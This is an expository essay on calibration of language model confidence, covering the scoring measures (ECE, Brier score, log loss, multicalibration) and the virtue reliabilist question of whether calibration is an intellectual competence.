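# Calibrated confidence in language models as an intellectual competence

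## Calibrated models and reliable knowers: the basic ideas

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a probable continuation of it. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

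Calibration is a term from statistics and forecasting. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have a related notion of reliability, and some of them build their whole theory on it. Ernest Sosa began to work out one such theory, virtue reliabilism, in the early 1980s, and John Greco developed his own version. According to virtue reliabilism, knowledge is true belief that comes from the knower's reliable intellectual abilities, such as good eyesight or a good memory. Whether a language model's calibration could also count as such an ability depends partly on where the model's confidence comes from and partly on what these philosophers require of an ability.

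### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text so far, the model computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If token i has the score s_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is a number that whoever runs the model can set. With three tokens scored 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising T to 2.5 gives 47%, 32% and 21%. The order stays the same, but the distribution is flatter.

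To write an answer, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what came before it. So a model defines a probability for every possible answer to a question, even if it is never asked to state its confidence. But these are probabilities that certain words come next. After "The capital of France is", some of the probability goes to "a" or "located", either of which could continue the sentence without making it false.

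In the first stage of training, developers take a very large body of text and, at each position, adjust the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. It is 0.69 if the model gave the token 50%, and 2.30 if it gave it only 10%. A model with only this training is called a base model. It can continue almost any kind of text, so after a question it may produce an answer or, as on an exam sheet, more questions.

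Most models in use have also had preference tuning. In the common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict which answer people will choose. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early account of the method, explains how to read the preference model's scores. If one answer scores Δ higher than another, the predicted chance that people prefer it is 1/(1 + e^−Δ), so a lead of one point means about 73%. The language model then writes many answers, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds that score well more probable. Some newer reinforcement learning instead bases the reward on an automatic check, such as whether the solution to a mathematics problem is correct. Ordinarily, neither kind of reward depends on whether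 the model's probabilities match its success rate.

The training stages seem to affect calibration differently. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) sums up the usual finding: base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and later tuning worsens their calibration even where it improves their accuracy. Some of this miscalibration may be easy to correct. In a quick experiment in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a model looked badly miscalibrated after RLHF, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on several tasks.

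### Three measures of confidence

Suppose a researcher wants to know how confident a model is that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Three common methods of measuring this can give three different numbers (the ones below are invented).

| Measure | What the researcher does | Confidence in "Canberra" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability | Reads the probability that the model gives to "Canberra" right after the question | 62% |
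| Sampled confidence | Asks the question ten times and counts the answers that mean Canberra; eight do | 80% |
| Stated confidence | Asks for an answer and a probability; the model writes "Canberra, 95%" | 95% |

Token probability works best when a single token is the whole answer, as with the letters A to D in a multiple-choice test. Open questions are harder because the same answer can be worded in many ways. As Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability is spread over all these strings, so the probability of any one of them is too low. Sampled confidence avoids this by counting answers with the same meaning together. Nakkiran and colleagues use a second language model to reduce each answer to a short form,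 then take the share of the most common short answer as the confidence.

Measuring stated confidence requires only a prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use one that asks for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". The model generates this probability token by token, like any other text, and nothing in the procedure ensures that it agrees with the other two measures.

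This division into three is fairly standard. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts the technical methods the same way. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), a philosophical paper, considers the same three as possible evidence of a model's credences, or degrees of belief in propositions. It raises doubts about whether any of them is currently good enough evidence. Its objection to token probability is that a token is not a proposition.

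The measures also differ in practice. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which the token probabilities of the answers explained only 4.9% of the variation in stated confidence. When the model rated the same answers a second time, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.63, so the stated numbers were not just noise.

Even one measure can give very different results for the same answers. Kim and Kang took answers from five open models on four sets of questions and changed only the text that preceded them. Their token score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which avoids penalizing long answers for their length. When the answers followed the bare question, the score averaged 0.149, and the models appeared underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. When the answers followed the prompt that had originally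 produced them, the score averaged 0.732, and the models appeared overconfident in all 20. So a claim that a model is calibrated means little unless it specifies the measure, and for token probability it should also specify the prompt.

### What it is to be calibrated

Suppose a model gives ten answers with 70% confidence each, and seven of them are right. At that level of confidence the model is calibrated. If nine had been right, it would have been underconfident, and if four had been right, overconfident. A fully calibrated model passes the same test at every level, so that for each number r,

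P(correct | confidence = r) = r

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defined calibration using the example of a weather forecaster, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) quotes. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated over a year if it rained on 80% of the days when the forecaster announced an 80% chance of rain, on 30% of the days with a 30% chance, and so on for every figure announced.

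Ten answers can illustrate calibration but are far too few to test it. A model whose answers each had a 70% chance of being right would get exactly seven out of ten only about 27% of the time. Researchers therefore use hundreds or thousands of questions. The result applies only to that set of questions, since a model can be calibrated on trivia and miscalibrated on mathematics. It also describes the answers as a group. A single answer such as "Canberra, 70%" is right or wrong, but it is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated on its own.

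Calibration is also different from accuracy. A model that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated. This is one reason to doubt that calibration alone is much of an intellectual achievement.

### Reliable processes

Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) is the original statement of process reliabilism. Goldman proposed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization, which everyone agrees are bad ways to form beliefs, are bad because they often produce false ones. Perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true beliefs. On this view, a belief is justified when a reliable process caused it. Someone who sees a mountain goat clearly from thirty yards is better justified in believing it is there than someone who glimpses it from far off, because close, unhurried looking leads to fewer mistakes.

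The believer need not know any of this. Someone who learned something from good evidence years ago can still be justified in believing it after forgetting the evidence. Goldman also understood a process as a general procedure that takes certain states as inputs and yields beliefs as outputs, which is not specific to humans. The procedure has to be a general type because a single event cannot have a success rate of 80%.

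The way a model answers questions fits much of this description, since it is a repeatable procedure and anyone can count its successes. The output does not obviously fit, because Goldman's theory is about beliefs and it is disputed whether a language model has any.

Later reliabilists extended the theory from outright beliefs to credences, or degrees of confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses one proposal on which a credence is justified if and only if a well-calibrated process produced it. Justification for a credence would then be very close to the calibration that machine-learning researchers already measure.

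### From processes to abilities

A person can use a reliable method by accident or trust good evidence on a whim. Greco (2004), in *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief*, therefore requires the knower to be reliable, not only the method or the evidence. This is the step from process reliabilism to virtue reliabilism, on which knowledge depends on whether a person gets things right because of their own ability.

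Sosa's standard illustration is an archer. According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, Sosa had put intellectual virtues at the centre of his theory since 1980, but introduced the archer in a 2007 book. In *Knowing full well*, Sosa (2008) calls a shot accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. If a skilled archer shoots well, but one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and a second blows it back into the bullseye, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because without the lucky second gust the arrow would have missed despite the archer's skill.

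Sosa treats beliefs the same way. A belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if it comes from competence, and apt if it is true because of that competence. He counts apt belief as knowledge. A competence is a disposition to succeed when one tries, given suitable conditions. Good eyesight is therefore a competence even though it works poorly in the dark or when the person is drunk.

Greco makes a similar point in terms of credit by comparing two catches by the baseball outfielder Ken Griffey Jr. In the first, Griffey runs to the wall, leaps and catches the ball. In the second, he falls on his face, and the ball bounces off his head into his glove. Only the first catch is to his credit. For Greco, a person gets credit for a true belief only if their reliable abilities are an important part of why they got it right. Someone who looks at a watch that stopped exactly twelve hours ago will believe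 the correct time. Their eyes are fine and trusting a watch is normally sensible, but they are right because of a coincidence.

Greco's lottery example is a bigger problem for the view that good calibration is enough for knowledge. A ticket holder who knows that the odds against winning are ten million to one, and so is almost certain of losing, is almost perfectly calibrated. Yet when the ticket loses, Greco denies that they knew it would, because chance is the most prominent part of the explanation of why they were right.

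### Why the reliabilist version might fit a machine

Another school of virtue epistemology, responsibilism, includes Linda Zagzebski and Lorraine Code. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* explains, reliabilists have in mind faculties such as perception and memory, while responsibilists have in mind traits that people cultivate, such as open-mindedness and conscientiousness. Responsibilist virtues typically involve good motives, so the knower has to care about the truth. Some philosophers think a complete theory needs both sorts of virtue. The difference is large for a machine, though, because researchers can measure how often a language model gets things right, but it is hard to say what would show that it cares about doing so.

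Sosa's scheme also applies well beyond human beings. He writes that a heart, a thermostat and a bridge can all perform well or badly, and that a puppet deserves a kind of credit if its good performance comes from its "state and constitution", though he would not call the puppet an agent. A thermostat has an aim, on this view, but the aim does not motivate it in the way that reasons motivate a person. Greco ties justification to the dispositions a person shows when trying to believe the truth. On either account, a language model does not automatically have an intellectual ability, but it would not need a good character to have one.

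In the earlier example, the model gave ten answers at 70% confidence and got seven right. Something inside the model may track how likely it is to be right on a given question, and the 70% may come from there. Or the model's own figures may have been far too high until an engineer found a temperature that brought them down to 70%. Or the questions on this test may have been just easy enough for the figures to fit. The count is the same in every case, just as the arrow in the bullseye looks the same whether or not there was any wind. The count therefore doesn't settle whether calibration is an ability of the model or a fact about its outputs that no ability explains.

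## What calibration measures and what it leaves out

To compare whole records rather than single confidence levels, researchers usually compute the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are correct. If bin m holds n_m of the N answers,

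ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and gets 80% of them right, then gives 40 answers with 55% confidence and gets 55% of them right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 points in the first bin and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

Measured calibration depends on how answers are grouped into confidence bins, because errors inside a bin can cancel. If half the answers in the 70–80% bin have 71% confidence and are right 79% of the time, while the other half have 79% confidence and are right 71% of the time, the bin looks perfectly calibrated even though the more confident answers are less accurate.

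### Two calibrated forecasters

Suppose 60 of 100 claims are true. Forecaster A gives every claim a 60% chance of being true. Forecaster B gives 60 of the claims a 90% chance, and 54 of them are true. B gives the other 40 a 15% chance, and 6 of them are true. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But someone deciding which claims to believe would learn a lot from B and only the overall proportion of true claims from A.

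The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, separates them. It is the average squared difference between the forecast q_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (q_i − y_i)²

Lower scores are better. A is off by 0.4 on the 60 true claims and by 0.6 on the 40 false ones, so its score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. B is off by 0.1 on 54 claims, 0.9 on 6, 0.85 on another 6 and 0.15 on the remaining 34, so its score is 0.105.

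In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, split the score into three parts. Group the claims by the forecast they received. Let q_k be the forecast for group k, n_k the number of claims in it, o_k the share of them that are true, and o the share of all claims that are true. Then

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ_k (n_k / N) (q_k − o_k)²

resolution = Σ_k (n_k / N) (o_k − o)²

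uncertainty = o (1 − o)

The name "reliability" is misleading because the term measures miscalibration, so a lower figure is better, and it has little to do with what Goldman or Sosa mean by a reliable process. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate groups of claims that are mostly true from groups that are mostly false. Uncertainty depends only on the proportion of claims that are true, so it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both forecasters.

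A and B both have a reliability term of zero, and their scores differ only because of resolution. A puts every claim in one group, so its resolution is also zero and its score equals the uncertainty, 0.24. B's resolution is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0.15 − 0.6)² = 0.135, so its score is 0.24 − 0.135 = 0.105.

Forecaster C sorts the claims exactly as B does but says 99% where B says 90%, and 1% where B says 15%. C is badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.11, but its Brier score of 0.118 is still far better than that of A, which is perfectly calibrated.

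| Forecaster | ECE | Resolution | Brier score | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (60% every time) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| B (90% or 15%) | 0 | 0.135 | 0.105 | 0.36 |
| C (99% or 1%) | 0.11 | 0.135 | 0.118 | 0.56 |

C's fault is also easy to repair. Anyone with the results can turn C into B by replacing 99% with 90% and 1% with 15%. The same method can't turn A into B, because A gave every claim the same number. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) describe forecasting as two tasks, sorting the cases into bins and labelling each bin with a probability. They say expertise lies in the sorting, and conclude that the Brier score is a better test of experts than calibration alone.

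They also prove that the labels can be corrected as the forecasts come in, by replacing each forecast with the frequency of the event on the earlier occasions when the forecaster gave that same number. Over a long enough run, this improves the Brier score by at least the original miscalibration, whatever the events turn out to be. Someone with a record of C's past forecasts and their outcomes could therefore correct for C's overconfidence without understanding any of the claims.

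Researchers who want to measure only the sorting often use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For true and false claims, with ties counted as half, AUROC is 0.5 for A and 0.875 for both B and C. It depends only on the ranking, so it can't detect C's overconfidence.

### Proper scoring rules

The table's last column uses the penalty from the first stage of a language model's training, applied to yes-or-no claims:

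log loss = −(1/N) Σ_i [y_i ln q_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − q_i)]

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a forecaster assigns 99% to a false claim, the squared error is 0.98 but the log loss is 4.6, and at 100% the log loss is infinite.

Log loss and the Brier score are proper scoring rules. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability distribution the outcome is drawn from, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. So a forecaster whose own probability for a claim is p expects to do best by reporting p.

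The proof for the Brier score takes one line. If the claim has probability p of being true and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is

p (1 − q)² + (1 − p) q² = p (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The reported probability q affects only the term (q − p)², which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. For log loss, the expected score is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is (q − p) / (q (1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the expected score is also lowest at q = p. This is part of why training on log loss tends to produce calibrated probabilities.

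Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the example of the absolute loss |y − q|. If a claim has a 60% chance of being true, reporting 60% gives an expected loss of 0.48, while reporting 100% gives only 0.40, so the rule rewards exaggeration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out a different weakness in ECE. B could say 60% every time, ignoring everything B knows about the individual claims, and still score a perfect zero.

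Even a proper score has to be compared with something. If A's claims were about tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, 0.24 would be the best score anyone could expect. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, therefore recommend proper scoring rules for comparing two forecasters, but not for deciding whether one forecaster knows an unknown process. The comparison can also depend on which rule is used. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that a procedure that becomes perfectly calibrated by the quadratic measure also does so under every bounded proper scoring rule. They then construct two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts whose ranking under the Brier score is reversed under another proper rule. Calibration therefore means the same thing under all these rules, but no single scale ranks forecasters by how informative they are.

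### Calibration without knowledge

A's trick works because A knows that 60% of the claims are true. Mathematicians have also asked whether a forecaster who knows nothing could be calibrated.

The question grew out of a result about Bayesians, who hold coherent degrees of belief, meaning ones that obey the laws of probability, and update them on new evidence. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) considered a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and sees what happens before forecasting the next. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. This holds for the days with a forecast near 30%, and for any other infinite selection of days made without seeing their outcomes in advance.

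Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory of coherence. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that they think the next day's maximum has an even chance of exceeding, but the maximum exceeds it on 80% of days. A sensible person would start to doubt the forecasts, but a coherent forecaster can't, because each new forecast already takes the whole record into account. They must still believe that the next maximum has an even chance of exceeding the temperature they name. So the fact that a forecaster expects to be calibrated is no evidence that they are.

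Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that for any coherent forecaster, this certainty is misplaced for some possible weather. For example, the chance of rain could depend on the forecast x, so that it is x + 50% when x is 50% or less, and 100% − x when x is more than 50%. The chance of rain is then 80% after a forecast of 30%, and 30% after a forecast of 70%, and no forecast ever matches the actual chance. The philosopher Gordon Belot notes that no forecasting system can pass even a much weaker test on every sequence. That test only requires forecasts to be right on average over the days with forecasts of at least 50%, and over the days with lower ones.

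A world that keeps a forecaster from becoming calibrated has to react to the forecasts. Forecasters can prevent this by choosing their forecasts partly at random. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that some randomized forecasting rule becomes calibrated on any sequence of outcomes. Each day's weather may depend on everything that has happened so far, but not on that day's random draw.

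Their later paper gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game. The forecaster can choose only 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. An imaginary opponent, traditionally called Nature, picks a sequence of wet and dry days, and the forecaster's penalty is the reliability term of the Brier score.

Suppose first that Nature has to announce its strategy in advance, including the odds of any random choices but not their results. Each day the forecaster can then work out the chance of rain given what has happened so far, and round it to the nearest permitted forecast. Rounding moves the number by at most 1/k, so over enough days the expected penalty is no more than about 1/k.

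But Nature doesn't announce its strategy. The minimax theorem applies to games in which one player's loss is the other's gain. It shows that if both players have finitely many options and may randomize, neither gains from hearing the other's strategy first. So if the forecaster can keep the penalty below 1/k against every announced strategy, one randomized rule must keep it below 1/k against all of them without an announcement. The penalty can be made as close to zero as desired by choosing a larger k.

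The rule uses only past forecasts and outcomes, not information about clouds or air pressure, so it would work equally well for elections or football. Foster and Vohra write in the later paper that a forecaster with no knowledge of meteorology would be indistinguishable, by the test of calibration, from one who knew the true probabilities.

The theorem doesn't show that language models become calibrated in this way. Its forecaster learns the outcome after every forecast, while a model answering a list of trivia questions usually gets no feedback until the end, if at all. But if ignorance and expertise can produce the same calibration record, as the theorem implies, the record alone can't show which of them produced it.

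### Calibration within groups

A stricter test requires calibration within subsets of cases as well as on average. Suppose it rains only on even-numbered days, and a forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain. The forecaster is calibrated over the whole period, but not on the even days or the odd days alone. To be calibrated on both sets, the forecaster must say close to 100% on even days and close to 0% on odd days. Checking subsets can therefore force a forecaster to have resolution.

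These checks can still miss a pattern. Foster and Vohra give the example of two dry days followed by two wet ones, over and over. Someone who always forecasts a 50% chance of rain passes the checks on both odd and even days, even though it always rains after two dry days. They also report a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra that extends the 1998 result. For any countable list of such checks, which can include every check a computer could carry out, some forecasting scheme eventually passes them all on every sequence. It seems wrong to call this scheme ignorant in the same sense as A, since it would have to pick up the pattern in a regular sequence. But it would learn the pattern from the outcomes and need not know anything beforehand.

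For predictions about people or texts, the corresponding demand is multicalibration, which computer scientists introduced in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) out of concern about discrimination. An algorithm that is calibrated over a whole population can still be systematically wrong about a minority. A multicalibrated predictor has to be calibrated within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. For each group g and each number r,

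P(correct | confidence = r, question in g) = r

Confidence estimates can be calibrated across a topic but wrong for particular groups of answers within it. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) studied a program that estimates how likely an answer from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, is to be correct. They had already calibrated the program within topics, and for the computer security answers it rated at 70–80%, the average rating was 76.1% and 74.7% were correct. But only 50.0% were correct when Qwen3-8B's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The average ratings of the two groups were almost identical.

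Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for such groups without specifying them in advance. They trained a program to place questions close together if a model made similar calibration errors on them, then averaged the errors in each neighbourhood. They tested 12 base models on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error, and that region contained 41% of the test questions on average. In several model families, calibration error varied more across regions in larger models. Other combinations showed much the same overconfidence everywhere, so a good overall figure does not always hide large errors.

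A common way to achieve multicalibration is to correct the scores group by group. A program finds the group and score with the largest gap between the score and the observed frequency, replaces the score with that frequency for that group, and repeats. Suppose the 60 claims that forecaster B rated at 90% are all about history and the other 40 are all about chemistry. Forecaster A rated all of them at 60%. Since 90% of the history claims are true, the program raises A's forecasts for them to 90%, which lowers A's Brier score by 0.6 × 0.3² = 0.054. It then reduces A's chemistry forecasts to 15%, which lowers the Brier score by another 0.4 × 0.45² = 0.081. The total reduction is 0.135, which equals B's resolution, and A's forecasts now match B's.

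So multicalibration can close the gap between A and B completely if someone supplies the right groups. If the true and false claims had been evenly mixed across history and chemistry, A would have passed on both subjects without changing anything. Fedorova and colleagues found that adding groups based on the model's reasoning to groups based on topic lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions, a useful but modest improvement. Choosing groups is also hard in practice. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) say that industry has made little use of multicalibration partly because groups must be specified by hand. Their own method, however, now runs in hundreds of models at Meta.

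If the groups were shrunk until each contained a single question, calibration would require the best possible probability for every question. For a settled fact, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, that probability is 0% or 100%. Calibration would then amount to finding the truth, but only because it would require knowing every answer.

### What a good record is evidence of

Whether calibration is a competence in Sosa's sense depends on what counts as success. A model can succeed in matching its confidence to how often its claims are true, even if it can't tell any true claim from a false one and would do no better with more effort. Greco's lottery player is in the same position, and would give the winning ticket the same odds as any other. Calibration alone therefore doesn't show an ability to find the truth.

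A defender of calibrated models might reply that calibration and resolution together do show an intellectual competence, and this reply has considerable merit. If B had picked 60 of the 100 claims at random, about 36 would have been true, and B's 54 would practically never occur by chance. B must have been responding to something that true claims have and false ones mostly lack, or relying on someone else who was. Relabelling A's forecasts could not have produced the same result.

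The reply works less well when a model rates its own answers, which is what most calibration studies of language models measure. A model that gets 99 of 100 questions right and says 99% each time has zero resolution, because its confidence doesn't distinguish the one wrong answer from the others. Another model gets only 10 right, but says 100% for those and 0% for the other 90. It is perfectly calibrated and has the highest resolution possible with that accuracy, 0.09, and its Brier score of zero is better than the first model's 0.0099. Yet the first model finds the truth almost ten times as often. Resolution here measures how well a model tells its right answers from its wrong ones, so evidence of an ability to find the truth has to come from its accuracy.

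The source of the resolution also matters. B could be an expert, be copying one, or have seen part of the answer key. In Fedorova and colleagues' work, some of the improvement came from a second program that labelled the first program's reasoning. Virtue reliabilists want to know whether the knower itself responds to the truth, but a good Brier score is evidence only that something in the whole system does.

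Another possible reply gives up the claim about finding truth and treats calibration as a separate ability, self-assessment. B and C are equally good at sorting claims, but B is better at judging how good the sorting is, which has practical value. Suppose someone trusts C's 99% and stakes $95 to win $5 on each of the 60 claims that C rates this highly. They win $270 on the 54 true claims and lose $570 on the 6 false ones, for a net loss of $300. If they had trusted B's 90% instead, they would have refused the bets. Foster and Hart prove a general version of this in *Proper Calibeating*. When people act on a series of forecasts, the amount they lose by trusting the forecasts instead of the observed frequencies exactly equals the miscalibration, measured by a scoring rule built from their gains and losses.

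Bad calibration can reveal poor self-assessment. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts by political and economic pundits between 1985 and 2005. The optimists gave probabilities of 65% to good outcomes that occurred 15% of the time, and the pessimists gave 70% to bad outcomes that occurred 12% of the time. Such a record is hard to explain unless the pundits misjudged how much they knew.

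Good calibration is weaker evidence because there are many other ways to achieve it. A does it by knowing one overall rate, and the forecaster in the 1998 theorem does it by continually correcting for past errors. C could rely on the clerk. None of them needs to judge how likely they are to be right about a particular claim. Requiring resolution about one's own answers rules out A's method, and withholding feedback rules out the other two. A better test of self-assessment would use unfamiliar questions of varying difficulty and withhold the results. If only 30% of the new claims were true, A would still say 60%, while someone who could assess their own reliability would become less confident before seeing any results.

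## What it would take for a degree of confidence to be apt

Sosa's archer either hits the target or misses, and a belief is either true or false. Degrees of confidence don't fit this pattern so easily. Someone who is 70% sure of a claim has a credence of 0.7 in it, and that credence doesn't become true if the claim turns out to be true. *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* (Tang 2016) points out that it would be odd to call a credence of 0.5 that the streets are wet either true or false. A single credence can't be calibrated either, because calibration is a property of a set of credences. So before anyone can ask whether a credence succeeded because of ability, or apply Greco's condition to it, they have to say what success would be.

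The success of a credence has to depend on its value, and not only on whether it falls on the correct side of 0.5. Tang gives an example. Suppose we know that it rains on 90% of days in our city, but we give rain a credence of only 0.51 every day for a month, and it rains every day. Every claim we favoured was true, but 0.51 was still much too low.

### Three standards of success

A degree of confidence could succeed by being close to the truth. The Brier score measures this with squared error, which for a credence of 0.7 is 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false. Success could instead mean matching a frequency, so that 0.7 succeeds if about 70% of similar claims are true. Or it could mean matching the evidence, so that 0.7 succeeds if the evidence supports the claim to about that degree.

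What counts as luck depends on the standard. *What is Justified Credence?* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes two people who are both 90% confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Aafira is confident because she remembers that about nine in ten days like today were followed by sun, while Halim is confident just because he likes the sun. If the evidence does support 90%, Halim has the right number by luck, whether or not tomorrow is sunny.

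| Standard | When a credence of 0.7 succeeds | What counts as luck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness to the truth | To a greater degree if the claim is true, to a lesser degree if it is false | The claim is true, but the person had no good reason to favour it |
| Match with a frequency | If about 70% of claims of that kind are true | The match holds only for the cases that happen to have come up |
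| Match with the evidence | If the evidence supports the claim to about 0.7 | The person arrived at 0.7 for some other reason |

Dunn (2014), in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, argues against using closeness to the truth to measure how reliable a process is. A process might detect blue patches in a tree and give a credence of 0.95 that a blue jay is there. If 95% of the patches are blue jays, its average squared error is 0.0475. Another process detects red patches and gives a credence of 0.7 that a cardinal is there. Because berries are red too, only 70% of the patches are cardinals, and the average squared error is 0.21. A third process detects blue patches as accurately as the first but gives a credence of only 0.6 that a blue jay is there, for an average squared error of 0.17. Measured by closeness to the truth, the third process is more reliable than the cardinal process, even though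 0.7 is the best credence to give on the basis of red patches and 0.6 is too low for blue ones.

This shows that average closeness to the truth depends on the difficulty of the task as well as on skill, just as a poor archer at ten yards may hit more often than a good one at a hundred. Getting close to the truth can still be the aim, as hitting the target is for both archers.

Whether a credence matches a frequency depends on which claims count as similar. In another of Tang's examples, Ida hears her biology teacher say in a low voice that Darwin was born in 1809, and gives this a credence of 0.9. The relevant class might be everything people say to her, everything teachers say, or only what this teacher says about Darwin, and the share of true claims may differ between them. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. Tang borrows a partial solution from William Alston, in which the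 mechanism that produced the credence determines the class. If the mechanism in Ida responds to this teacher's claims about Darwin, whatever the pitch of the voice, those are the claims to count. A match can also be too easy to achieve. Anyone who has a credence in the negation of every claim they consider can be perfectly calibrated by giving every claim and every negation 0.5, because exactly half of them must be true.

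Requiring a credence to match the evidence rules out these easy successes, but if the evidence is misleading, the credence that fits it best will be far from the truth. Defenders of this standard must also explain what it means for evidence to support a claim to degree 0.7.

### Credences as knowledge

Sarah Moss (2018) argues that credences can be knowledge in the same way as beliefs. On her view, a credence of 0.4 that it is raining can be knowledge, even though it is well short of a belief that it is raining.

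Konek's (2016) *Probabilistic Knowledge and Cognitive Ability* gives one reason for this view. Amy phones the post office to ask whether her package arrived this morning, and the receptionist checks the driver's schedule and says "It probably was." If the receptionist is reliable, Amy now seems to know that her package was probably delivered. But she hasn't come to believe that it was delivered, or that there is a high chance that it was. The morning is over, so she knows that the chance is now either 0 or 1. If she could conclude that it was high, she could also conclude that it was 1, and the receptionist gave her no reason to be certain. Her credence has changed instead, so her knowledge seems to consist in that credence.

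The other main reason comes from luck. In a Gettier case, named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier, someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. Konek adapts one from Zagzebski. Mary comes home with her daughter, sees a man slouched in a chair and whispers that Daddy is probably sleeping. The man is her husband's brother Rob, who looks like him. Mary thought Rob was out of the country. But her husband, Bob, is asleep in another chair, out of her view.

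Mary's high credence that Bob is asleep in the living room does well by all three standards. It is close to the truth, it fits her evidence, and credences she forms this way are presumably right about as often as they should be. But it has the same flaw as a true belief in an ordinary Gettier case. Moss explains the flaw by saying that neither is knowledge, which makes sense only if credences can be knowledge.

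A sceptic could say, without appealing to knowledge, that avoiding luck is good in itself for both credences and beliefs. Konek thinks it is better to name a positive quality that lucky credences and lucky beliefs both lack. The question about aptness doesn't depend on who is right, because both sides can agree that ability doesn't explain why Mary's credence is accurate. A credence can therefore be close to the truth and well supported without being apt.

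### Evidence must explain the accuracy

Konek wants to say what it takes for ability to explain a credence's accuracy. An obvious proposal is that the credence must be accurate because a reliable way of forming credences produced it. Suppose a doctor runs blood tests and a lumbar puncture, reasons well from the results and becomes confident that the patient has multiple sclerosis. If the patient does have it, and the doctor's good reasoning explains why the credence is accurate, the proposal correctly attributes that accuracy to the doctor's ability.

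But it is too demanding. Suppose the patient has locked himself in his flat, and the doctor can only talk to him through the door. With so little evidence, a good doctor might give each of five illnesses a credence of 0.2. At most one of these is likely to be right, so most of her credence is on illnesses he doesn't have, and she will be about equally inaccurate with every patient she can't examine. Her method does not tend to produce highly accurate credences, even though any skilled doctor would do much the same.

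Konek therefore drops the demand for high reliability. For credences to be knowledge, he now requires that "your evidence explains their accuracy to the greatest degree possible". A skilled thinker's accuracy depends on how much evidence she has, how specific it is, and whether it is helpful or misleading. It should depend as little as possible on anything else, such as whether a hunch happened to be right. The doctor at the door meets this condition because her lack of evidence explains why she isn't more accurate.

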